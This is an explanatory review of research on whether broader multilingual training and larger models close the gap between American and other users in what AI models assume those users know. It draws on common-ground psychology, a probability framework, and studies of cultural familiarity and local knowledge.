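# Does better multilingual coverage remove cultural disparities in what AI models assume users know?

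## What a model assumes its user knows, and why more languages might help

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people in nearly every country ask them questions, often without mentioning where they live. Every answer leaves some things unexplained, and how much it should explain depends on the reader.

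A hypothetical user in Lagos asks a model in English what a percentile is. The model answers that a student at the 90th percentile on the SAT scored higher than 90 percent of test-takers, without explaining that the SAT is an exam many American teenagers take when they apply to university. Later, still without mentioning Nigeria, she asks what to cook for twenty guests. The model recommends jollof rice, which she has eaten all her life, and describes it as "a West African dish of rice simmered with tomatoes and peppers".

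The answer about percentiles fails to explain something the user does not know (under-explaining), and the answer about dinner explains something she already knows (over-explaining). Both are errors in assumed familiarity, which is what an answer treats the user as already knowing. Readers can see it in what the answer explains and what it leaves unexplained. In this report, "the model assumes" is shorthand for this property of its answers and makes no claim about beliefs inside the model. The SAT and jollof rice are culture-specific items, meaning words, names, customs or references that people from one culture usually know and others often do not.

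The familiarity gap is the difference between US and other users in how often a model misjudges what they know. If a model misjudged this for 10 percent of American users and 25 percent of everyone else, the gap would be 15 percentage points. To measure the gap directly, researchers have to find out what users know and then check what the answers explain to them. Few have done this, and much more often they have used a proxy measure, such as whether an answer gives distances in miles or which country's employment law it describes. Proxy measures are indirect evidence at best, since an answer can use kilometres and still not explain what the SAT is.

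Many people expect the gap to close without anyone working on it, because models get larger and learn from more languages every year. If models misjudge what people in Lagos know because they were trained on too little text from Lagos, more of that text should fix the problem. Whether it does depends on what it takes to guess what a stranger knows, which people do constantly and fairly well.

### How people guess what others know

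The central idea in the human research is common ground, the knowledge that a speaker and listener share and believe they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, hold that two people cannot even begin to coordinate on the content of a conversation without assuming a lot of common ground. A fact is not common ground merely because both people know it. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on common ground, Ken and Maggy plan to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must believe that both of them expect this, and that this belief is mutual. Otherwise Ken might stay at home because he fears that Maggy will.

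The beliefs about beliefs go on forever if they are spelled out in full. The encyclopedia entry sets out a finite version that the philosopher David Lewis found in 1969. A proposition is common ground for a group if there is some basis, such as an agreement or a known membership, that meets three conditions: everyone in the group has information that the basis holds; the basis indicates to each of them that everyone has this information; and the basis indicates the proposition to each of them. For example, if two strangers discover that they both grew up in Lagos, that discovery is a basis for taking jollof rice as known, even though neither has mentioned it to the other.

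People who have met before can rely on their shared experiences, which the psychologist Herbert Clark calls personal common ground. Strangers must rely on communal common ground, the knowledge that comes with belonging to a community. San Franciscans can say "Noe Valley" to each other without adding that it is a neighbourhood, and doctors can say "infarction" to each other without defining it. Everyone belongs to many communities. In the entry's example, Julia is a Californian, an electrical engineer, a Lutheran and a keen skier, and she shares different knowledge with each group. People learn which communities others belong to through introductions and questions ("Are you from around here?"), and they also infer it from accent, age and clothes.

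A chatbot answering a new user has only the message to go on, with no shared history or visual cues such as clothing. According to the encyclopedia entry, chatbots also do not belong to any cultural community except the very broad one of "English speakers", and their general knowledge is not organised by community. A nuclear physicist starting a conversation will therefore wonder whether it is all right to mention leptons. The chatbot, in turn, may be unable to tell from the first message whether the user is a physicist or a curious schoolchild.

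Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, used the name audience design for the way speakers fit their words to particular listeners. For example, a speaker may use a name alone or add a description, depending on what the listener knows. In an experiment by Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark (1987), people who knew New York City and people who did not worked in pairs, talking as they put pictures of its landmarks in order. The partners worked out each other's level of expertise almost at once and adjusted their names and descriptions. Those who knew the city also supplied names, which those who did not know it picked up.

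*What's in a Name?* (Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus, 2016) reviews later experiments on this choice of form, in which volunteers learned made-up names for made-up creatures and then had to refer to the creatures for a partner. Speakers mostly reserved the bare name for creatures whose names they thought the partner knew. When they were unsure, they tended to use the name and a description together. Speakers who had only been told by the experimenter which names their partner had learned still adjusted, but less accurately than those who had learned the shared names alongside their partner. So telling a human speaker what a listener knows helps somewhat, but it is a poor substitute for shared experience.

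Speakers can adjust a description based on a guess about what their listener knows. In *Adjustment of speaker’s referential expressions to an addressee’s likely knowledge*, participants had to get a partner to identify film characters without having established which ones the partner knew. They gave more information, especially physical description, for characters the partner probably did not know.

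The guesses also err in a predictable direction. Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss (1992) asked people to estimate how many others could identify various public figures. The estimates tracked the actual numbers reasonably well, but people who recognised a face gave higher estimates for it than people who didn't. Psychologists call this bias the curse of knowledge. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) cites earlier work in which explicit warnings and financial incentives failed to remove it.

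Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus doubt that the bias is as irrational as it looks. Most people talk mostly to people like themselves, so a speaker's own knowledge is a sensible first estimate of what a listener knows, which the speaker can revise as evidence comes in. In probabilistic terms, it is a strong prior. It works well among students at one university but badly when the listener comes from somewhere else.

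When a speaker wrongly assumes that a listener knows something, the harm is usually small, because the listener can ask and the speaker can explain. Newspaper reporters get no such feedback, so they have to imagine a class of readers and infer what those readers know in common. A chatbot also writes its first reply without feedback, but the user can write back to ask what the SAT is. To do so, she has to notice that she is missing something and use an extra turn to ask about it, which an American user does not have to do.

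### Splitting the guess into two parts

The human research suggests that a good guess about a stranger needs knowledge of two different things: what people in various communities know, and which communities this stranger belongs to. Probability theory allows a clean separation. Let *c* be a concept, such as the SAT, and let *b* run over the backgrounds that the user might have. Then

P(user knows *c* | message) = Σ_b P(knows *c* | *b*) × P(*b* | message)

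The chance that the user knows *c* is a weighted average, across backgrounds, of the share of people with each background who know *c*. The weight for each background is the chance that the writer of this message has it. If the average falls below some threshold, the answer should explain *c*.

The threshold reflects how bad each error is. Let *U* be the harm of leaving *c* unexplained to someone who does not know it, *O* the harm of explaining it to someone who does, and *p* the chance that the user knows it. Explaining is better when (1 − *p*) × *U* is greater than *p* × *O*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *U* / (*U* + *O*). A threshold of 0.6 treats under-explaining as 1.5 times as bad as over-explaining. That seems reasonable for a short gloss in an answer about percentiles, but the ratio will vary with the task. In medical instructions, for example, a missing explanation does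 far more harm than an unnecessary one.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 95 percent of people in the US know what the SAT is, that a model's estimate for people elsewhere is 30 percent, and that the threshold for leaving a term unexplained is 0.6. The message is a short question in English about percentiles. A quarter of the people who send such messages live in the US, but the model answers as if half did. The total is then 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.625, which is just over the threshold, so the model doesn't explain the SAT. The table shows how the total changes with the assumed share of US users and the estimates of what people know.

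| Chance that the user is in the US | Share of people elsewhere who know the SAT | Chance that the user knows the SAT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.625 | left unexplained |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4625 | explained |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.575 | explained |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.725 | left unexplained |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.665 | left unexplained |

Correcting the model's guess about the user from 0.5 to the true 0.25 fixes the answer. Better knowledge about other places can sometimes fix it too, even if the guess about the user stays wrong. Suppose the true share of people elsewhere who know the SAT is 0.2. If the model learns this but still guesses 0.5 for the user, its estimate of the probability that the user knows the SAT drops to 0.575, and it includes the explanation.

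This repair works only sometimes, and it worked here because the guess about the user was only moderately wrong. If the assumed chance that the user is American is 0.7, the corrected figure is not enough to bring the total below the threshold, and the last row shows that even a figure of zero would not be. Once that chance passes about 0.63, Americans alone contribute more than 0.6 to the total, so no fact about the rest of the world can bring it below the threshold.

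Jollof rice is a harsher case. Suppose 98 percent of Nigerians and 20 percent of other people know the dish, and the model sees a 10 percent chance that the user is Nigerian. It then estimates a 27.8 percent chance that the user knows the dish, so it explains it. If the model had wrongly believed that only 50 percent of Nigerians know the dish, its estimate would have been 23 percent. Correcting that error would raise the estimate by less than five percentage points, and the model would still explain the dish. Knowledge about a community affects the estimate only in proportion to the chance that the user belongs to it.

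To shrink the familiarity gap for the SAT, a model has to give different answers to different people. The true familiarity figures are 95 percent in the US and 20 percent elsewhere. If a model gives the same answer to everyone who asks about percentiles and leaves the SAT unexplained, it misjudges 5 percent of Americans and 80 percent of other users. If it explains the SAT to everyone, it misjudges 95 percent of Americans and 20 percent of other users. Explaining the SAT produces fewer errors overall, since three quarters of the users live outside the US, but the gap is 75 points either way and only changes direction. A model that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would misjudge 5 percent of Americans and 20 percent of other users.

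The formula uses the message only as evidence about the user's background, but a message can also show directly what the user knows. Someone who asks how colleges combine scores from several SAT sittings knows what the SAT is, wherever they live. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus found that people also make broader inferences of this kind, using the way a partner used one name to infer which other names the partner was likely to know. The formula is also simplified by using countries as backgrounds, which is crude. A Nigerian who teaches at an international school may know the SAT better than many Americans do. The formula works with any list of backgrounds, so a finer list would make the sum longer but still correct.

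The formula describes what a good guess would have to take into account, and its terms identify where a guess can fail, whether or not a language model actually computes the sum. The general approach is not new. *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience* presents a computational model of communal common ground for cases where the speaker does not know who is listening.

### What multilingual coverage means

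People who expect broader training to close the gap usually talk about multilingual coverage. The phrase can mean the number of languages in a model's training text, the amount of text in each language, or how well the model performs in each language on tests of translation, comprehension or general knowledge.

Coverage can easily improve in one of these senses without improving in the others. A developer can add fifty languages to the training text but include so little of each that the model can barely write in them. Performance can rise without any new text from a place, because skills learned in one language partly carry over to others. A model might do very well on school physics in Swahili and still know almost nothing about what people in Mombasa talk about. The argument about assumed familiarity depends more on the right kind of text than on a high number of languages.

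Language coverage in any of these senses also differs from coverage of places. The useful unit for places is the locale, a country or region with its own facts, such as its laws, units of measurement and emergency number. One language may serve many locales. An essay in Communications of the ACM explains the difference using two terms from semiotics, the study of signs. Semantic competence makes someone a user of a language, while encyclopedic competence, the background knowledge that a culture takes for granted, marks them as belonging to that culture. Two Spanish speakers from different Latin American countries may understand each other's vocabulary and still miss what certain words mean in context. The essay also borrows Umberto Eco's idea of the Model Reader, the reader with just the knowledge that a text needs in order to work. A text that mentions the SAT without explaining it has an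 American as its Model Reader.

A larger model trained on the same text can retain more of the rare facts in it, including facts about places the text seldom mentions. So people who expect the gap to close by itself are counting on broader training text and larger models, both of which are supposed to increase what the model knows.

### The argument for coverage

Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

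1. The familiarity gap comes from missing knowledge about places other than the US.
2. Broader training supplies that knowledge.
3. The language of a message shows whose knowledge to assume.
4. The model applies all this when it writes.

If all four hold, broader training should remove the gap, or most of it. Later sections test each premise.

The first two premises concern the left-hand factor in the formula, P(knows *c* | *b*). For jollof rice, this factor is the share of people in a place such as Nigeria, Norway or Texas who have heard of the dish. Any decent cookbook can teach a model what jollof rice is, but the argument needs broader training to teach it who knows what, and few texts state such facts outright.

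There is good reason to think that training could still teach a model what local users know. Writers practise audience design, explaining only what they think their readers need explained. A Lagos newspaper prints "jollof rice" without explanation, while an American food magazine adds a line of description. To predict both kinds of text, a model has to learn where such descriptions appear. The unexplained names in local writing therefore record what thousands of writers expected their neighbours to know. This is the best argument for coverage, stronger than the loose idea that a model should "know more about Africa". But it requires text that local people wrote for each other. An American news report translated into Yoruba may carry the American reporter's assumptions about what readers know.

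The third premise concerns the right-hand factor, P(*b* | message). A message in Yoruba very probably comes from someone with ties to Nigeria or its neighbours, so a model that reads Yoruba gets a strong clue about the user's background. A message in English or Spanish gives a much weaker clue. An explicit prompt states the user's country ("I live in Lagos"), while an implicit prompt leaves the model to infer it from the language or from other cues, such as a currency or a street name. When nothing in the conversation names a country, an answer may still presuppose one, called the default country, for example by giving an American emergency number. The third premise is that in implicit prompts, the language alone is usually enough to displace a wrong default.

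The fourth premise needs stating because knowledge does not always change behavior. A person can know that a guest is vegetarian and still serve ham out of habit. Something similar could happen in models because developers train them in stages. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use. Suppose a base model has learned to leave jollof rice unexplained in text that reads like a Lagos newspaper. The further training might teach it a single style that explains the same terms to every user. The model would still have the knowledge, but would not use it when answering.

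### The rival view

The rival view is that models already know enough about what Nigerians and Norwegians are familiar with, or soon will, but go wrong because they misjudge the user's background. On this view, the error in the example is the 0.5 that should have been 0.25, and teaching the model more facts about the world would not correct it.

In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß make a related distinction between what language models know and what their users know. They write that research on language models has paid great attention to the first and commonly ignored the second. In their example, a man asks how old the king of France is. A helpful partner needs to know that France has no king, and also to notice that the man believes it has one.

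An experiment with people gives the rival view some support. Tullis and Feder had 131 students answer forty trivia questions, see the correct answers, and estimate what percentage of other participants would know each answer without having studied it. The students went through the whole set three times. The true percentages came from a separate group of 100 people who had already answered the questions without studying. As the students learned the answers, their average estimate moved further from the true percentage, and they became less able to tell which questions were easy for others and which were hard.

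Struggling with a question on first sight is decent evidence that others will struggle too. Once the students had learned the answers, they lost this evidence, which was the best they had about other people, and the correct answers gave them nothing to replace it. Tullis and Feder reject the usual explanation, that the students could not set their own knowledge aside. The students relied less on their own experience of the questions as the rounds went on, and when a later experiment reduced that reliance further, their estimates did not improve.

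The experiment is only loosely parallel to language models, because a model trained on Nigerian newspapers gets evidence about what Nigerians know, while the list of trivia answers gave the students no evidence about what their peers knew. A defender of coverage can fairly reply that the experiment shows the harm of learning facts without learning who knows them, and that a model can learn both from text by local writers for local readers. The experiment still counts against the simpler idea that knowing more automatically makes someone a better judge of what others know.

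Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus's reading of the curse of knowledge suggests how a model might misjudge its users' backgrounds. If a speaker's first guess about a stranger reflects the people that speaker usually deals with, a model's first guess may reflect the readers for whom most of its training text was written. For a model trained largely on American text, those readers would be American. On this account, more text from elsewhere might help by shifting the first guess, so the two views overlap more than they seem to. They still differ over a user who writes in English from Lagos, because models already handle English best and her use of it doesn't show which country she is in.

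Simple tests could help distinguish the two views. If the problem is missing knowledge, a model should do badly when asked outright which things Nigerians are likely to know, and adding "I live in Lagos" to a message should help little, since the model would lack the knowledge to use that information. If the problem is inference, the model should answer the outright question well, and the added sentence should improve its answers at once. If the fourth premise fails, the model would give the right figures for Nigeria and correctly identify the user as Nigerian, but would still explain to her what jollof rice is.

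## Direct tests of what models think people know

The first premise of the argument for coverage is that the familiarity gap comes from models' missing knowledge about places outside the US. Researchers can test this by telling a model which country a reader comes from, so that it does not have to infer it, and checking whether it can identify what that reader does not know. If the premise is right, the model should do well for American readers and worse for others.

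In *Reading between the Lines*, Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025) ran a test like this with Goodreads book reviews. They recruited 50 people online (8 from India, 22 from Mexico and 20 from the US) and showed them English-language reviews of books from Ethiopia, India and the US. Each person read some of the 57 reviews and highlighted whatever seemed unfamiliar or hard to understand.

In a pilot study, the researchers asked people to mark only what they did not understand because of their culture. Participants found it difficult to speak for a whole culture, and cultural gaps were hard to separate from other kinds. The main study therefore asked people simply to mark what they found difficult. The researchers then had GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, sort the highlighted passages into cultural and non-cultural ones, with an error margin they estimated at about 15 percent.

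Readers highlighted nothing in about half of the readings (one person reading one review) and a cultural difficulty in a third. Indians and Americans highlighted cultural difficulties more often for each other's books than for their own. Indians did so in 48 percent of their readings about American books and 34 percent of those about Indian books, and Americans did so in 41 percent of their readings about Indian books and 33 percent of those about American books. Indians often highlighted Al Gore and Hemingway, while Mexicans and Americans often highlighted "topper", an Indian word for a student at the top of the class. But Americans also highlighted Muir Woods, a forest in California, so a person's country is only a rough guide to what they know.

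The researchers then gave GPT-4o the reviews along with a description of the reader, such as a well-educated lover of fiction who grew up in urban India, and asked it to list every culture-specific item that this reader might find hard. The lists included about 65% of the cultural difficulties that readers had marked (recall), so a model that explained exactly the listed items would leave about a third of those difficulties unexplained. Readers had marked about 49% of the listed items (precision), so about half of the model's explanations would cover things that readers had not marked as cultural difficulties.

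Recall was similar for all three countries. *What LLMs get wrong about culture — and how to fix them* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where most of the team works, quotes Saha saying that models "do equally bad across cultures". Saha found this surprising because earlier research had shown that models centre on the West.

### What equal scores show

This is direct evidence about assumed familiarity, because it compares the model's guesses with what real readers had marked. The result counts against the first premise. Once the prompt stated the country, GPT-4o predicted the difficulties of Indian and Mexican readers about as well as those of Americans. If it had lacked knowledge about India or Mexico in particular, its recall should have been lower for those readers.

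The scores were low for everyone, partly because of how the study counted errors. A reference that would puzzle many Indians counted as a false alarm if none of the eight Indian readers marked it. The sorting step also labelled "topper" a non-cultural difficulty, so GPT-4o lost precision for listing a word that American and Mexican readers had found hard.

Readers from the same country also disagreed about which cultural passages were difficult. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, agreement was 0.14 among Indians, 0.14 among Mexicans and 0.11 among Americans. With this much disagreement, no model can accurately predict one reader's difficulties from their country alone.

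Equal recall is also weaker evidence than it looks. Readers in all three countries had trouble with most of the passages that people marked most often, so a model could get similar scores by flagging the same obscure references for everyone. There is some sign of this in GPT-4o's lists for fiction and non-fiction readers from the same country, which overlapped more than the real readers' lists did.

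The choice of reviews may also have made the test easier for GPT-4o. The researchers picked reviews in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had found at least one item that would be unfamiliar to some readers. Reviews whose unfamiliar items GPT-3.5 missed were therefore less likely to be included, and GPT-4o may miss some of the same kinds of items.

The Indian readers each read about 26 reviews and the others about 11, so the three countries contributed similar numbers of readings. But eight people's tastes and education are a weak basis for a claim about India. All the reviews were in English, the study targeted educated urban readers, and India and Mexico are large countries with a lot of writing online, so equal results there provide little evidence about Zambia or Papua New Guinea.

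Missing data probably matters more in such places. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) compared models' predictions with survey results from many countries. The predictions were more accurate for richer countries and those where more people use the internet. Depending on the model, internet use accounted for 8 to 24 percent of the variation in error between countries, and income for 11 to 27 percent. This is a proxy, since predicting what people think about climate action is different from predicting which words they recognise. Still, it suggests that the first premise could be wrong about Mexico and partly right about Zambia.

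Finally, Saha and colleagues gave the model the reader's country and asked it directly what the reader would find hard. Ordinary users do neither, so the test doesn't show whether a model would work out that someone is Indian or use that conclusion when answering. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that models often fail to use what they infer.

### Judging what other people find hard

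Tests unrelated to culture may help explain why GPT-4o did poorly even for Americans. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more than 20 models estimate how hard students would find questions in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. Being good at answering the questions often made a model worse at estimating their difficulty. The models struggled to reproduce weaker students' limits even when the researchers told them which level of ability to imagine.

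Similarly, as Tullis and Feder's students learned the answers to trivia questions, they became worse at judging which ones others would find easy. A model that can explain both Al Gore and "topper" has similar trouble judging what readers know, wherever they live. More training text could make it more knowledgeable without making it better at recognising what others don't know.

More information about a person doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026), seven models used years of workplace Slack messages from 27 colleagues to estimate how much each person knew about various work topics. On a scale from 0 to 100, the estimates differed from the colleagues' own ratings by 21 to 33 points on average. Estimates were worse for people who had written very little, but beyond a low minimum, extra messages did not consistently reduce the error.

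Both studies directly measure models' estimates of what people know, but neither compares countries. They show that this kind of judgement is difficult for models in general, which would produce errors for all users. A familiarity gap also requires a reason for the errors to affect some users more than others.

### Who sounds like a local

A gap could still appear when the prompt doesn't specify whose knowledge the model should assume. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) looked for one by having five models write interview scripts in which a journalist talks to a local person about the culture of that person's country. The prompts, 400 for each of ten countries, varied the local person's name, age, gender and occupation but did not specify where the journalist came from.

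For each script, the researchers asked another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, whether the interviewer's language suggested someone from outside the interviewee's culture. The outsider percentage for a country is the share of its scripts for which o4-mini answered yes. For GPT-4o, it was 6.5 percent for the US, 42 percent for China, 51 percent for India and 73 percent for Papua New Guinea, and it averaged 58 percent across the nine countries other than the US. The other four models' percentages were also lowest for the US and highest for Papua New Guinea.

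These results are a proxy for assumed familiarity. An interviewer who sounds foreign may still leave local terms unexplained, and one who sounds local may explain them for readers. The judgement is also difficult. Two people who labelled 100 of the scripts had an agreement of 0.60 on a similar scale, and agreement among the two of them and o4-mini was 0.53.

Part of the gap may reflect a reasonable guess about the audience, since a request in English for a report on the cultures of Papua New Guinea sounds like an assignment for a foreign correspondent. But the prompts about the US had the same wording and could also have been for a foreign reporter, and there the models almost always wrote the interviewer as a local.

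Wan and colleagues then tested two explanations for the gap. The first was that models know American culture too well and other cultures too little, which is essentially the first premise of the argument for coverage. To supply the missing knowledge, the researchers collected web pages about each culture and added the five most relevant ones to the prompt. They tried Wikipedia as a formal source and the discussion site Reddit as an informal one. In a preliminary run on GPT-4o, neither source reduced the bias.

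This is evidence against the premise, but it comes from one model and one kind of fix. If GPT-4o had written like an outsider because it lacked facts about Zambia, giving it those facts should have helped. But a Wikipedia article about a Zambian ceremony usually explains it to people who have never seen it, so it presents the facts as an outsider would. The better argument for coverage relies on training with a great deal of text that local people wrote for each other. Some Reddit threads are closer to that, but putting five documents in a prompt is a weak substitute for training on thousands of local newspapers.

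### Equal treatment by explaining everything

The second explanation was that the models did not consider what makes an interview fair. The researchers added ten guidelines, written by GPT-4o, to the prompt. These included avoiding assumptions about a culture and asking how the interviewee would explain a custom to someone unfamiliar with it. The researchers also tried more elaborate methods, including one in which GPT-4o reviewed its own script and could rewrite it over several rounds. These methods reduced the gap, and the researchers conclude that the second explanation is correct.

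That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because an instruction can change what a model writes regardless of what caused the original tendency. The model also became fair in an odd way, as the table of GPT-4o's outsider percentages shows. The experiment used only 50 prompts per country, so a single figure could be off by as much as 14 points by chance, and the starting figures differ somewhat from those in the full test.

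| Method | US | China | India | Papua New Guinea | Gap between the US and the average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 43 | 41 | 81 | 56 |
| Fairness guidelines | 49 | 77 | 93 | 100 | 37 |
| Repeated review and rewriting | 80 | 94 | 89 | 98 | 13 |

The gap shrank because the interviewer became an outsider to the US as well. GPT-4o's outsider percentages for China and India rose sharply, so it had not started writing about those countries as a local would. Other models changed in a similar way. With the guidelines, the outsider percentage for Alibaba's Qwen model rose from 4 to 89 for the US and from 95 to 98 for Papua New Guinea. Mistral's model was an exception, since its figure for Papua New Guinea fell from 89 to 76 under one method, but its figure for the US still rose from 5 to 52.

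One of the rewritten scripts was GPT-4o's interview with Henry, a 50-year-old American writer. In the first version, the journalist asked about Thanksgiving as if everyone knew the holiday. The model reviewed the script and criticised it for assuming shared knowledge and for not sounding enough like an outsider's work. After two rewrites, the journalist asked Henry what a reader unfamiliar with the holiday should understand first and how to explain Thanksgiving to someone who had never heard of it.

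The new version is better for a reader in Lagos who does not know the holiday, but most American readers don't need it. Whether the change is an improvement depends on who is reading, which the outsider percentage doesn't take into account.

The same thing could happen to the familiarity gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95 percent of Americans know Thanksgiving, that 95 percent of Zambians know a certain Zambian ceremony, and that a model describes each custom to people from the custom's home country.

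| What the model explains | Americans misjudged | Zambians misjudged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Zambian ceremony | 5% | 95% | 90 points |
| Both customs | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Neither custom | 5% | 5% | 0 |

Explaining both customs closes the gap because Americans then have their own custom explained to them, as Zambians already did. Leaving both unexplained also closes it, with far fewer errors, but an American who asks about the Zambian ceremony then gets no help. Studies should therefore report how often the model is wrong for each group as well as the difference between groups, because the difference alone cannot distinguish a model that judges everyone well from one that assumes nobody knows anything.

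### How models frame answers to real questions

Interview scripts are an unusual task, and the models had to invent both speakers. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) examined answers to real people's questions. The researchers collected about 376,000 posts from Reddit forums connected with India, China, the Philippines, the US, South Korea, Russia and Turkey. Three fairly small open models, versions of Llama, Gemma and Ministral, answered every post. The researchers then audited how the answers were framed with a system called FRANZ, which uses a language model to label each answer as an insider's or an outsider's and to identify features such as empathy and sweeping statements about groups.

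All three models mostly answered as outsiders. Ministral wrote as an insider about 11 percent more often than the other two, and it ranked first or tied for first in every country. All three models received the same questions, so the difference comes from the models, and the researchers suspect it reflects differences in training. The difference doesn't show that Ministral knows more about these countries, because the audit measured the stance of each answer without checking its facts.

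The audit cannot show whether Americans get better treatment than others, because people on the Indian and American forums asked about different things. The researchers warn against comparing countries for this reason. The choice of forum also doesn't reliably show who is asking, since someone who posts in a forum called AskAnAmerican may well be writing from abroad.

The insider label is also an imperfect measure of assumed familiarity. Insider answers were more likely to show empathy, and the researchers caution that the same phrases may trigger both labels. For example, "I understand how frustrating that is" contains first-person wording that can make an answer look like an insider's, but it doesn't show what the model assumes the reader knows.

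The audit's closest measure of over- and under-explaining was a label for whether an answer gave enough information without giving too much. In most comparisons, answers that passed were neither more nor less likely to take an insider's perspective. Human reviewers agreed with the label only 71 and 82 percent of the time, and nobody asked the original posters what they already knew. Even so, the weak link suggests a model could learn to sound more local without getting better at deciding what to explain.

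### Evidence from more recent studies

Two studies from September 2026 use different proxies for what models think people know. In *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), people and models wrote deliberately ambiguous clues to pictures. People drew on films such as *Frozen* and *Pocahontas*, the band Metallica and stock phrases, all widely known in the English-speaking world. The models tended to avoid such references, even when the prompt invited allusions. As in the rewritten Thanksgiving interview, the models wrote as if they could count on very little shared culture. However, this may be a stylistic habit rather than the result of a low estimate of what people know.

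The other study gives the first premise some support. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four frontier models' estimates of what people in different societies consider acceptable with survey data. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. Writing the prompts in the local survey language helped only modestly. The study could not determine whether the cause was missing knowledge about particular societies, a poor way of drawing out what the models know, or a general difficulty with numerical estimates.

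If models underestimate differences in familiarity in the same way, telling them a user's country would help less than it should. In the earlier SAT example, a model might estimate the 75-point difference between Americans and other people at less than half its size, or under 38 points. Given that a user lives in Nigeria, it would then lower its estimate of what she knows by far too little. Nobody has shown that models underestimate differences in familiarity this way, but the possibility is a reason not to conclude from GPT-4o's equal scores that models can already estimate well enough what people in different countries know.

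Repeating Saha and colleagues' test with a current model and readers from more countries would help answer the question. Translations would also be useful, because translators regularly decide what foreign readers need explained. *PETra* (2025), a multilingual collection of translated texts, records where translations spell out background knowledge that the original left implicit. Models sometimes do this too. In an example from *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), a model translating "Al's was around the corner" into Italian added the word for "shop", although it had not considered the particular audience as a human translator would. Researchers could ask a model to adapt the same text for readers in several countries and compare its additions with the translators'. They would still need to ask some of those readers what they knew, since translators can misjudge their audience too.

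## What broader language training and larger models improve

The second premise of the argument for coverage is that broader training teaches models about places outside the US. GPT-4o's similar recall for Indian, Mexican and American readers could not settle this, because there is plenty of text about India and Mexico online. Researchers have tested the premise far more often by asking models about local facts and values, which only indirectly measures what models assume users know. A model can give the date of a battle in Thai history without being able to tell whether most Thais have heard of it, and it can predict Danish opinion on divorce without being able to tell which words a Dane needs explained.

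### Newer models know more about more places

The evidence for the premise is good when it comes to facts. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources rather than translating American trivia. Each question has a single short answer. The score, out of 100, combines the share of all questions a model answered correctly with the share it answered correctly among those it attempted.

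Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, scored 45.4, 50.9 and 55.6 overall. The table gives scores in seven of the languages for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (which had the best overall score) and Doubao 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

| Language of the questions | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.0 | 58.8 | 74.9 | 53.3 |
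| Portuguese | 57.5 | 59.4 | 70.7 | 56.1 |
| Chinese | 32.0 | 44.5 | 56.8 | 55.7 |
| Japanese | 30.1 | 48.0 | 52.8 | 27.6 |
| Korean | 46.6 | 62.4 | 73.9 | 34.0 |
| Thai | 45.1 | 58.5 | 71.0 | 30.9 |
| Malay | 39.3 | 51.8 | 70.4 | 33.4 |

All the models answered the same questions within each row, but scores in different rows are hard to compare because some sets of questions are harder than others. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.2 in every language, by 7.8 points in English and by an average of 10.4 points in the other ten. This cut English's lead over the average of the others from 5.7 points to 3.1. The lead was 6.5 points for GPT-5.4, so it did not fall steadily, but the overall drop is the kind of change the premise predicts.

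Models may know even more about some places than such scores suggest. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Masked Advantage* that a poor command of the local language hides part of this knowledge. They tested about 80 models on general questions that require no local knowledge and on questions about places where 13 languages other than English are spoken. The models answered both kinds in English and in the local language.

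Suppose, for illustration, that a model is ten points less accurate in Greek than in English on general questions, but only three points less accurate on questions about Greece. If weaker Greek were the only factor, the gap should be about ten points on both sets of questions. The seven-point difference suggests that, after accounting for its weaker Greek, the model recalls facts about Greece more easily in Greek. Zhang and colleagues did the same subtraction on a statistical scale that separates a model's ability from question difficulty.

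On general questions, models always did better in English, and the odds of a correct answer in the local language were on average a little under half the odds in English. After subtracting this gap from the results on local questions, the local language had the advantage in 98 percent of model-language pairs. In Telugu and Nepali, which have the least text of the 13 languages, models did much worse than in English on general questions but only slightly worse on local ones. In Chinese and French, they did better than in English on local questions even without the subtraction.

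If this is right, training that improves a model's Telugu would also improve its access to information it already has about Telugu-speaking places. That is a strong point for coverage, but the test's design may exaggerate it. The general questions were first written in English, while the local questions were first written in the local language and a model translated them into English. If translation makes questions harder, both steps favour the local language in the subtraction. Native speakers checked the English versions and rejected poor ones, which reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out.

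*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) found a different result using questions written in English and translated into six languages. The questions drew on English Wikipedia and covered wars, leaders, monuments and national parks in nine countries. The models often answered questions about a country more accurately in English than in its main language. They were older and weaker models, so both studies may be right, but the contrast is a reason for caution about the 98 percent.

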